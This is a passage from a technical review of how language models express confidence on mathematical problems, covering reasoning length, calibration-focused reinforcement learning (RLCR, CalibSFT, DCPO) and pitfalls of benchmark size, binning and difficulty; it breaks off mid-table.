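If an attempt helps, a longer and more careful attempt might help more. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length. All of them stated their confidence after solving. The reasoning models were better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.218, against 0.295 for its counterpart Qwen2.5.

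Two of the three exceptions were on the mathematical sets, where the ordinary version of GLM-4 had a higher AUROC than its reasoning version. Yoon and colleagues explain that ordinary models often lowered their confidence from 95% to 85% when their result was not among the options, and they regard this as an unearned advantage. But a result that matches none of the options is a real sign of error, much like an answer of 13.5 people in the flu problem.

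To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on trivia questions. Removing its detours, in which it tried alternatives or went back on a step, raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, with almost no change in accuracy. Removing its explicit discussion of its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. So the model's calibration depended more on its thinking about the question than on its thinking about its confidence. Forcing the model to continue by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration further. Yoon and colleagues ran none of these tests on mathematics, where a detour is more likely to change the answer.

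Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On the science questions of GPQA, longer reasoning raised accuracy and improved calibration. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that reasoning can't supply if the model has forgotten them, it barely raised accuracy, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Mathematics is probably closer to GPQA, as long as the model is capable of solving the problem.

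### The internal signals before solving

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied solving and confidence rating separately inside small open models. They used one prompt that required only a solution, another that required only a confidence rating, and a third that required both. They could use Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity just before it began to answer the first prompt to predict how often it would solve a problem in repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. They could also predict its stated confidence from its activity under the second prompt.

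Each prediction uses a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, and the weights define a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine here stayed below 0.04, so stated confidence depended little on the signal that predicted success. When Miao and Ungar used that signal to raise or lower the stated confidence of another model, Mistral-7B, its ECE on MATH fell from 0.351 to 0.033.

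Miao and Ungar also compared the two directions using differences in average activity between high and low confidence and between high and low accuracy. The cosine reached 0.26 when the prompt required only a rating and −0.63 when it required both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and conclude that solving disrupts confidence. But the combined prompt put the rating first, and they recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had solved anything. The result therefore shows the effect of telling the model to solve the problem, and it does not conflict with the evidence that confidence improves after an attempt.

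### Whether solving first counts

Moran and Whiting define the ability they seek as assessing one's capabilities without exercising them, which excludes solving the problem inline. They attribute Yoon and colleagues' results to computation rather than self-knowledge. The editing experiment gives this interpretation some support, since reflecting on confidence added little beyond thinking about the question.

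Checking one's own work is a standard case of monitoring. Nelson and Narens counted confidence in an answer already given as monitoring, and experiments on human confidence usually collect ratings after each answer. Kumaran and colleagues say that models form internal signals of confidence while they generate an answer, even when nobody has asked for a rating. If so, monitoring may be part of solving, and a test that prevents a model from solving the problem could also remove the monitoring it is meant to measure.

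However, confidence reported after solving can still count as monitoring if it separates sound attempts from unsound ones. Almost every attempt ends in an answer, so a model that reports 95% whenever it reaches one is not monitoring its work. In the flu problem, the model reached an answer but reported 30%, which required it to detect a problem in its own work.

A model's confidence after solving may not depend on privileged access to its own workings. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session, with no memory of the first, and told it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a session that had not produced the reasoning could still judge it, at least on non-mathematical questions.

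Under the functional view, confidence before solving and confidence after solving both count as metacognition, and the more accurate one is preferable. In mathematics, that is usually confidence after solving. Researchers who want to separate monitoring from skill can also count both, but attempting a problem gives the model extra evidence, so a higher AUROC after solving does not prove that the model uses its evidence better.

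Under the control view, prospective and retrospective confidence are both needed because they inform different decisions. Retrospective confidence can prompt a model to check or withhold an answer, while prospective confidence can help it decide how much effort to spend. Models do not seem to use prospective confidence this way. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), accuracy generally rose with confidence stated before or after solving, but no model consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low. Only the privileged-access view gives a strong reason to require prospective confidence, because retrospective confidence could come from checking the written solution, which anyone who can read it can do.

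### An experiment to separate the two

A decisive test would use two models that are equally good at mathematics but fail on different problems. Each would state its confidence under a tight token limit with hidden reasoning switched off. The researchers would discard any response that contained working, and any problem that either model could answer correctly within the same limit. Both models would then solve the remaining problems. If the model that was more confident about a problem was the one that solved it, that would be evidence of self-knowledge, as in the pairwise test by Moran and Whiting.

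In a second stage, each model would rate both models' solutions without being told which model wrote them. If a model rated its own solutions no more accurately than the other model did, its confidence after solving would be ordinary mathematical checking. If it rated them more accurately, it would have kept some information from the attempt that the written solution did not show.

Moran and Whiting could not stop some of their models from solving the problems before rating their confidence. Miao and Ungar separated solving from rating but did not compare one model's confidence with another's success. The full experiment would also have to be large. If the more confident model succeeded on 55% of the problems that only one of the two solved, it would take about 400 such problems to distinguish that rate from chance. The small models that Ashuach and colleagues tested were both right or both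 wrong on about 75% of mathematical problems, so an experiment with similar models would need about 1,600 problems to get those 400.

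## What training on the Brier score teaches a model

The four views also disagree about what a good score means once researchers have trained a model to get one. If a teacher gives marks for accurate confidence, her students' confidence will probably become more accurate. But one student may earn the marks by learning to notice her own mistakes, while another may learn that she usually gets about 80% of the homework right and write "80%" beside every answer.

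A model can improve its scores with the second student's method. If it gets 80 of 100 problems right and is certain of every answer, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.20. If training lowers its confidence to 0.80 on every answer, its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.16. It is then the same as the invented Model A, and its confidence still doesn't show which answers are wrong. A rise in AUROC would be better evidence of monitoring, though the model might only have learned which kinds of problem it tends to solve.

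### Rewards for correct answers only

Most reasoning models learn mathematics through reinforcement learning in which a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model gives it 99% confidence or 10%, so training doesn't push the model towards the lower number.

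Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 15,000 mathematical problems. Its average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math rose from 56.1% to 72.9%, and its average ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26. The ECE fell only because the model was right more often while staying almost certain of every answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found much the same in Qwen3-8B. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Over five sets of competition problems, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as its accuracy improved, but the AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. They point out that a model can get the highest reward by putting all its probability on a single correct solution. They suggest that this near-certainty carries over to new problems,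 where the favoured solution may be wrong.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues make overconfidence costly by subtracting the squared error of the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With y for the outcome and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

reward = y − (c − y)²

Wu, Liu and colleagues reached the same formula by averaging over thresholds for declining. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

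Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. It earns p on average for correctness. Its expected squared error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the proof that the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is therefore

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The best confidence is c = p, which makes the last term zero and leaves an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If the answer 70 has a 60% chance of being right and the answer 49 has a 30% chance, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

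Without the reward for correctness, the best expected reward for an answer would be −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for the answer 70. The model could do better by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0. Under RLCR, the absurd answer still earns 0, but 70 earns 0.36 on average.

Some other strictly proper scores would not work in place of the squared error. Damani and colleagues give the example of the logarithmic score, whose penalties are unlimited. It subtracts −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The best expected reward for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is then 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the absurd answer again gets a higher reward. An honest answer gets a higher expected reward than the absurd one only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

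The table shows the results on the three mathematical sets.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| The same, with a separate classifier supplying confidence | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

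RLCR barely reduced accuracy and improved every measure of confidence. However, its Brier score of 0.17 is only modestly better than the score of about 0.20 the model would have had if its confidence in every answer equaled its average accuracy. The warm-up helped more. The model was first trained on 500 solutions with comments on their uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. But the warm-up also seems to have damaged the model's other abilities. Its accuracy on five non-mathematical question sets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

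The classifier was a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge the first copy's solutions. It ranked them as well as the best RLCR model ranked its own, so confidence estimates this good can come from a model other than the one that solved the problem.

In RLCR, the model also analyses its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this accounts for only part of the gain in calibration. On HotpotQA, leaving out the analysis raised the ECE of a model trained with RLCR from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to a model trained only for correct answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

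Even after RLCR, a model's confidence scores may be inconsistent. If it answers 70 with 80% confidence in one attempt and 49 with 70% confidence in another, the scores cannot both be right, because the problem has only one answer and they add up to 150%. Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to the same question. On HotpotQA, which it had trained on, the totals were close to 100%. On datasets it had not trained on, they were often higher, though not as high as without RLCR.

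### Confidence that stays at a few high values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states, and most models state very few different ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training problem from Qwen3-8B and two other small models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

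Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the same clustering in models that had been trained with RLCR. They note that random variation in a stated confidence lowers the reward. A model that outputs 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than one that always outputs 0.8. Training therefore favours giving the same number every time in the same situation. The number could still differ between situations, but in practice it rarely did. Instead of using written numbers, they reserve two tokens for "high" and "low" and take the relative probability of "high" as the confidence. This can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly.

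When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two other methods that reward accurate confidence, ECE improved from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC worsened from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models had mostly lowered their usual confidence, whether or not an answer was correct.

The finished RLCR model did better on separate test problems, where its average AUROC over eight mathematical sets was 0.824, up from 0.719 before training. The training curve and the test results may measure different things, because training skipped any problem that the model solved in every attempt or in none. If the researchers measured the training curve on the remaining problems, recognising very easy and very hard problems would have helped much less there than on the test sets.

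The model's confidence also responded too little to difficulty. From MATH-500 to MinervaMath, a harder set of quantitative problems, its Pass@1 (the share of single attempts that succeed) fell by 39.1 percentage points, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7. Within MinervaMath, its AUROC was 0.616, hardly better than the 0.608 it had before training.

Wang, Luo and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose the model states the confidence value cᵢ with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the expected reward for stating cᵢ, and J the average reward over all the values it might state. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called logits, and training changes the logit of cᵢ in proportion to

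πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

How much training changes the probability of a confidence value depends on how often the model already states that value and how much better than average the value is. A value the model almost never states will therefore hardly become more likely, however good it is.

A model might have a 30% chance of solving each problem in a group, but give its confidence as 0.95 in 98% of attempts and as 0.30, the right value, in the other 2%. The change to the logit of 0.30 is then proportional to 0.008. If the model gave each number half the time, this would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. When the model gives 0.30 only 2% of the time, there is also an 85% chance that it never does so in eight attempts at a problem, in which case it learns nothing about that value from those attempts.

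Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each training problem and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.90 for those and 0.40 for the ten wrong ones. The average target is still 0.80, so the best single confidence for the problem stays the same.

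Most of these targets were 0 or 1, because the model often solved a problem either every time or never. The researchers therefore selected the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. The model learned to imitate the confidence in all the examples, but it learned to imitate the reasoning only in those with right answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Pass@1 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
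|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.719 |
| Correct answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.732 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.799 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.824 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.863 |

These are averages over the eight mathematical sets, and the combination was best on every measure. On MinervaMath, adding CalibSFT to RLCR cut the ECE from 0.23 to 0.12 and raised the AUROC from 0.616 to 0.730. The model's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better, and was also lower on average.

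CalibSFT alone also did some harm on GSM8K, where the model got 94.6% of the answers right but its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Its average confidence was therefore probably around 64%. Balanced examples had taught it to state low confidence far too often for such easy problems. RLCR then brought the ECE down to 0.028.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR hardly reduced accuracy in the original tests, but Ma and colleagues found a larger drop. On the 2024 AIME, their RLCR model got 32.8% of its answers right, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only for correct answers.

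They argue that the two parts of the reward conflict when a model is overconfident. If the model is generally more confident when it is right, making right answers more likely also tends to raise its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They treat the success rate as fixed when working out what calibration requires. But a rising success rate also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than their mathematics implies.

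Another possible cause is the reward formula. At a given confidence c, the RLCR reward is 2c higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Once a model has learned to give 10% confidence on hard problems, solving one raises the reward by only 0.2, compared with 1 when the reward depends on correctness alone. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which may offset some of this reduction.

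Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), in which the reward for correctness affects only the model's reasoning and answer, while a second reward affects only its stated confidence. The target for confidence combines the success rate of the group of attempts with each attempt's own result, much as in CalibSFT.

| Problem set | Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
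|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Correct answers only | 88.0% | 0.105 | 0.475 |
| | RLCR | 90.2% | 0.051 | 0.782 |
| | DCPO | 90.2% | 0.049 | 0.861 |
| AIME 2024 | Correct answers only | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 |
| | RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| | DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |
| AIME 2025 | Correct answers only | 28.3% | 0.593 | 0.568 |
| | RLCR | 24.1% | 0.134 | 0.621 |
| | DCPO | 28.3% | 0.130 | 0.951 |

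DCPO did at least as well as RLCR on every measure here, and it matched or beat the accuracy of the model trained only for correct answers. Removing only the separation lowered average accuracy over five problem sets from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.258.

However, the accuracy gap between RLCR and DCPO on the 2024 AIME amounts to fewer than three of its 30 problems. Wang, Luo and colleagues also compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, using a different training procedure, and found that RLCR did not reduce accuracy. Over their eight sets, RLCR was slightly more accurate than DCPO (65.3% against 64.7%) and had a higher AUROC (0.824 against 0.782), but its ECE was worse (0.145 against 0.122). Separate rewards may help, but the evidence that RLCR harms mathematical ability is mixed.

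DCPO's confidence reward also uses the absolute distance from the target, which can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a model solves a problem in 80% of its attempts, and the two parts of the target count equally. The targets are again 0.90 for right answers and 0.40 for wrong ones. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it maximizes its expected reward by giving a confidence of 0.90 every time. With squared distance, the best confidence would be 0.80, which matches its success rate.

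### Tracking accuracy and tracking consistency

A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones for more than one reason. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and answered without written reasoning. The arithmetic set, which the researchers call MATH, consists of simple calculations they put together themselves and is unrelated to the competition problems of the same name.

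The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state their confidence as a number but read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity.

They then asked what the trained predictions followed. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Its consistency is how far it concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong. If it gives probability pⱼ to option j out of M options,

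consistency = 1 + (Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log M

This is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it is equally likely to choose any of them.

In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more the models' predictions followed their consistency rather than their accuracy. On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were held out of training but still very familiar, because they were easy multiplication and the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their predictions followed consistency.

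An invented example shows how consistency can mislead. A model has to choose the value of −3² from 9, −9, 6 and −6. The answer is −9, because the square applies only to the 3, but the model almost always squares −3. It gives 9 a probability of 0.97 and each other option 0.01, so its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. On a second question, it gives the right option 0.40 and the other three 0.20 each, and its consistency is 0.04. If its confidence followed consistency, it would be far more confident on the first question, which it almost never gets right, than on the second, which it gets right 40% of the time.

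Qwen3.5-9B made this kind of error on the medical questions. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, even though it consistently chose a wrong option on many of them. A model could learn from its results that it tends to get problems like −3² wrong, but only if its training included similar problems.

Training a model to base its confidence on how consistently it answers can still improve its scores greatly. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models without giving them any correct answers. A model attempted each problem 32 times, and the target confidence for each answer was based on the share of attempts that gave it. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.753 to 0.120 and its AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.882. The researchers trained and tested on the same problems, so the model may partly have memorised how well its attempts agreed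 on each one.

Zhang and colleagues' method also rewards the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 21.7% to 30.8%. A model trained this way could settle on the same wrong answer every time and become almost certain of it. To make this less likely, they base the targets mainly on the model's earlier answers and update them slowly.

### Rating one answer and comparing two

A person can express confidence by rating how sure they are of each answer or by saying which of two answers is more likely to be right. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested whether a model trained on one of these tasks can also do the other. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, trivia and academic questions. They based the training targets on how often each model's repeated answers to a question agreed. For ratings,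 they converted each level of agreement into the success rate usually found at that level.

After training on ratings for GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on new problems from the same set rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The initial ECE of 0.75 suggests the model got no more than a quarter of these easy problems right, perhaps because it had to answer without showing its working. Training did not noticeably change its accuracy, so better mathematics cannot explain these improvements.

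Training on one task helped little with the other. On questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions, training a model to compare questions did not improve how well its ratings ranked its answers, and training on ratings did not reliably improve comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of drawing on a single sense of uncertainty. Training on both tasks raised GPT-4.1-mini's combined AUROC for ratings on the three new subjects to 0.76, from 0.73 with training on ratings alone. For Llama, it improved ratings but not comparisons.

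In the comparison task, GPT-4.1-mini had to choose which of two GSM8K math problems it was more likely to solve. Its chance of choosing the problem on which its repeated answers agreed more rose from 0.61 before training to 0.75 after. When it could solve only one of the two, its chance of choosing that one barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. Its choices followed the training signal, the consistency of its answers, more closely, but it did not get better at predicting its own success.

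### What each view concludes

On the functional view, training improves a model's self-monitoring if the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones on new problems, whatever signal it uses. By this standard, RLCR and the methods built on it have improved monitoring in mathematics, but the improvement only partly carries over to other subjects. After RLCR training on mathematics, the Qwen3-8B model that Zhang and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.080 on American competition problems. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, its ECE was 0.730 and its AUROC was only 0.658. Wu, Liu and colleagues also found poor calibration on factual questions after mathematical training.

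Researchers can separate monitoring from skill by comparing models that solve the same share of problems. RLCR did better at monitoring by this measure, with an AUROC 0.20 higher than that of a model with almost the same accuracy. To find out how much of the gain comes from recognising hard problems, researchers would also need to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Xi and colleagues did.

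The control view's standard is harder to meet, because these methods train a model to report its confidence but not to act on it. The poor transfer between rating and comparing suggests that a model may not use what it has learned even in a closely related decision. Damani and colleagues improved accuracy by sampling several answers and weighting each by its stated confidence, but a program, not the model, did the weighting.

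If metacognition requires privileged access, it matters whether the model learned to track its accuracy or its consistency. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, because an observer who saw the model's results on similar questions could learn the same thing. Tracking consistency is closer to first-person knowledge in their comparison, because the signal is a property of the model's own state. That makes consistency the better candidate for self-knowledge, even though it fails on −3². But an outsider can measure a model's consistency by asking the same question many times, and a similar model may be consistent on the same questions. To count as privileged access, a model's confidence would have to predict its own consistency better than another model could from the question.

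## How problem sets and grading limit the scores

The gains from training, like all scores for confidence, depend on which problems the researchers chose and how they graded the answers. On an easy problem set, a model that is certain of every answer gets an excellent Brier score. If a grading program rejects correct answers, a calibrated model looks overconfident.

### Easy problem sets

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME and on that year's Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). If a model with this accuracy gave every answer a confidence of 100%, its Brier score would be 0.030. If it always gave 97%, it would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029. Replacing 100% confidence with a constant confidence equal to the accuracy, a, improves the Brier score by (1 − a)². At 60% accuracy, the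 score would improve by 0.16, from 0.40 to 0.24.

AUROC doesn't help here either, because there are so few errors. A model that gets 29 of the AIME's 30 problems right makes one error, so its AUROC depends on where that answer ranks by confidence. Random confidence scores would have a 10% chance of producing an AUROC above 0.9.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published MATH-500 score. Their developers may have left the benchmark out because it is saturated, or because of its cost.

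The obvious remedy is harder problems. Dekoninck and colleagues, who run the mathematics testing platform MathArena, have replaced its competition problems with questions from recent research papers. They made the August 2026 edition of their main set, ArXivMath, harder, but GPT-6.1 Sol still got 96.5% of it right. GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers on that edition as guesses. That would be excellent monitoring if the model rarely presented its right answers as guesses.

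Easy sets also make Brier scores hard to compare. Xu and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence from five prompts and corrected it using graded examples. The table shows their results, with the score of a constant forecast and the skill score calculated from them.

| Problem set | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Brier skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.24 | 0.862 |
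| GSM-Hard | 44.6% | 0.160 | 0.247 | 0.35 | 0.844 |

The Brier score on GSM8K is less than half the one on GSM-Hard, but most of the difference comes from Murphy's uncertainty term, which is small when a model gets nearly everything right. The skill score, which compares the model's confidence with a constant forecast, is higher on GSM-Hard. It isn't fully comparable across the two sets either, because confidence that ranks answers equally well, as the nearly identical AUROCs suggest it does here, usually removes a smaller share of the uncertainty when errors are rare.

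### Small problem sets

The AIME's 30 problems are a small sample of the problems its setters might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score:

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

With an accuracy a of 80% on n = 30 problems, the standard error of the accuracy is 7.3 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 66% to 94%.

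The standard error formula is unreliable for small problem sets. If a model gets all 30 problems right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that solves 95% of such problems would get a perfect score about one time in five. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred problems. Exact binomial intervals keep a nonzero width even when every answer is right.

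Running the model several times on each problem removes only part of the variance in its score. Miller divides this variance into two parts, one from the choice of problems and one from differences in a model's answers to the same problem. More runs reduce only the variance in the answers. In Miller's example, where the model's success rates on individual problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four runs per problem halve the total variance, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 30 such problems, four runs would lower the standard error from 9.1 points to 6.5, and no number of runs would bring it below 5.3. For a model that always solves the same 24 problems and always fails the other six, more runs would not lower the standard error at all. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which tests models on the AIME and HMMT, therefore counts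 problems, not runs, in its significance tests.

A score is also less precise than the number of problems suggests when some of the problems are related. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 versions as independent, and 1.62 points when grouping the versions of each problem.

When two models attempt the same problems, comparing them problem by problem reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because both tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose one model gets 80% of the AIME right and another 70%. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 11 points to 8, which is still too large to tell the models apart. The same method works for Brier scores, using the squared error on each problem instead of the mark. *evalci* (2026),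 a small Python library, does these calculations from a table of results for each problem. ECE and AUROC are not simple averages over problems, so researchers usually estimate their errors by repeatedly resampling the problems.

### Bins

ECE is also biased upward in small samples, because it averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives all 30 of its answers a confidence of 80%. It will rarely get exactly 24 right, and chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.06. If the confidences varied slightly around 80% and the answers were split into five bins of six, the average ECE would be about 0.13. With 500 answers, it would be about 0.014 for one bin and 0.045 for ten bins of 50.

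*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating how much of the measured error is due to chance and subtracting it. This correction matters most with many bins or few answers. The corrected estimate can fall slightly below zero, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the correction for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use the uncorrected measure reject calibrated models too often.

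The choice of bins matters even in larger samples. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) calculated GPT-5.2's ECE with different bins from the same answers to general-knowledge questions. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with ten bins that held equal numbers of answers. GPT-5.2 gave most answers one of a few confidence values, so a slight change in a bin's boundary could move a large group of answers into another bin. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins.

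### Hard and easy problems

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In an experiment in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), 87% of participants passed an easy first level, more than their confidence implied. On the later, harder levels, they were overconfident.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found the same hard-easy effect in 11 models. The researchers preregistered the study, committing in advance to a plan of analysis. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they got 79% of the questions right. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

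Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers wrote another, called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

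This pattern appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose Model C reports 87.5% confidence on problems where it is 95% accurate, 80% where it is 80% accurate, and 60% where it is 40% accurate. Model D has the same accuracy on each group but always reports 95% confidence. On the easiest problems, D is perfectly calibrated and C is underconfident by 7.5 points. On the hardest, C is overconfident by 20 points and D by 55. A researcher who tested only the easiest problems would call D better calibrated, while one who tested only the hardest would choose C. A test of only the middle group would show no bias in C.

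The study measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A score of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. Model C would score 0.5 and Model D would score 1. On LifeEval, the effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which averaged 0.17, than in ordinary chat models, which averaged 0.73.

None of the six question sets was mathematical, but mathematical results show a similar pattern. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a model with a Brier reward. Its confidence fell only a quarter as much as its accuracy between MATH-500 and a harder set, which corresponds to a value of about 0.75.

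If problems are chosen because models failed them, the models are almost certain to look overconfident. If a calibrated model gives 20% confidence to each of 100 answers and a researcher keeps only the 80 it gets wrong, it will look overconfident by 20 points. MathArena's Apex set consists of 12 problems that four leading models had failed on every attempt. Dekoninck and colleagues began this final selection with 24 candidates, but half had flaws that made them unsolvable. On a flawed problem, a model can reason correctly, be justifiably confident, and still get no credit. The conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' study had a different bias, because the model chose them itself.

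Reporting confidence and accuracy separately for each difficulty level would reveal most of these effects. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) uses the cleaned version of Omni-MATH, which suits this because it sorts problems into ten levels.

### The confidence scale

Stated confidence also depends on the scale researchers use. Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on GSM8K and on questions about general knowledge and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, and they accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

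This clustering limits AUROC by producing many ties. Fan and colleagues measure it by the effective number of confidence values, 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers with each value. If all the values were equally common, this would equal the number of values. A model whose confidence is 95 on half its answers, 90 on a quarter and 100 on a quarter has 2.7 effective values. All the models they tested that wrote their confidence as a number had fewer than ten.

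Dai and Wang also tried other scales, telling the models each time that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant certainty. The table shows metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) for four of the models.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
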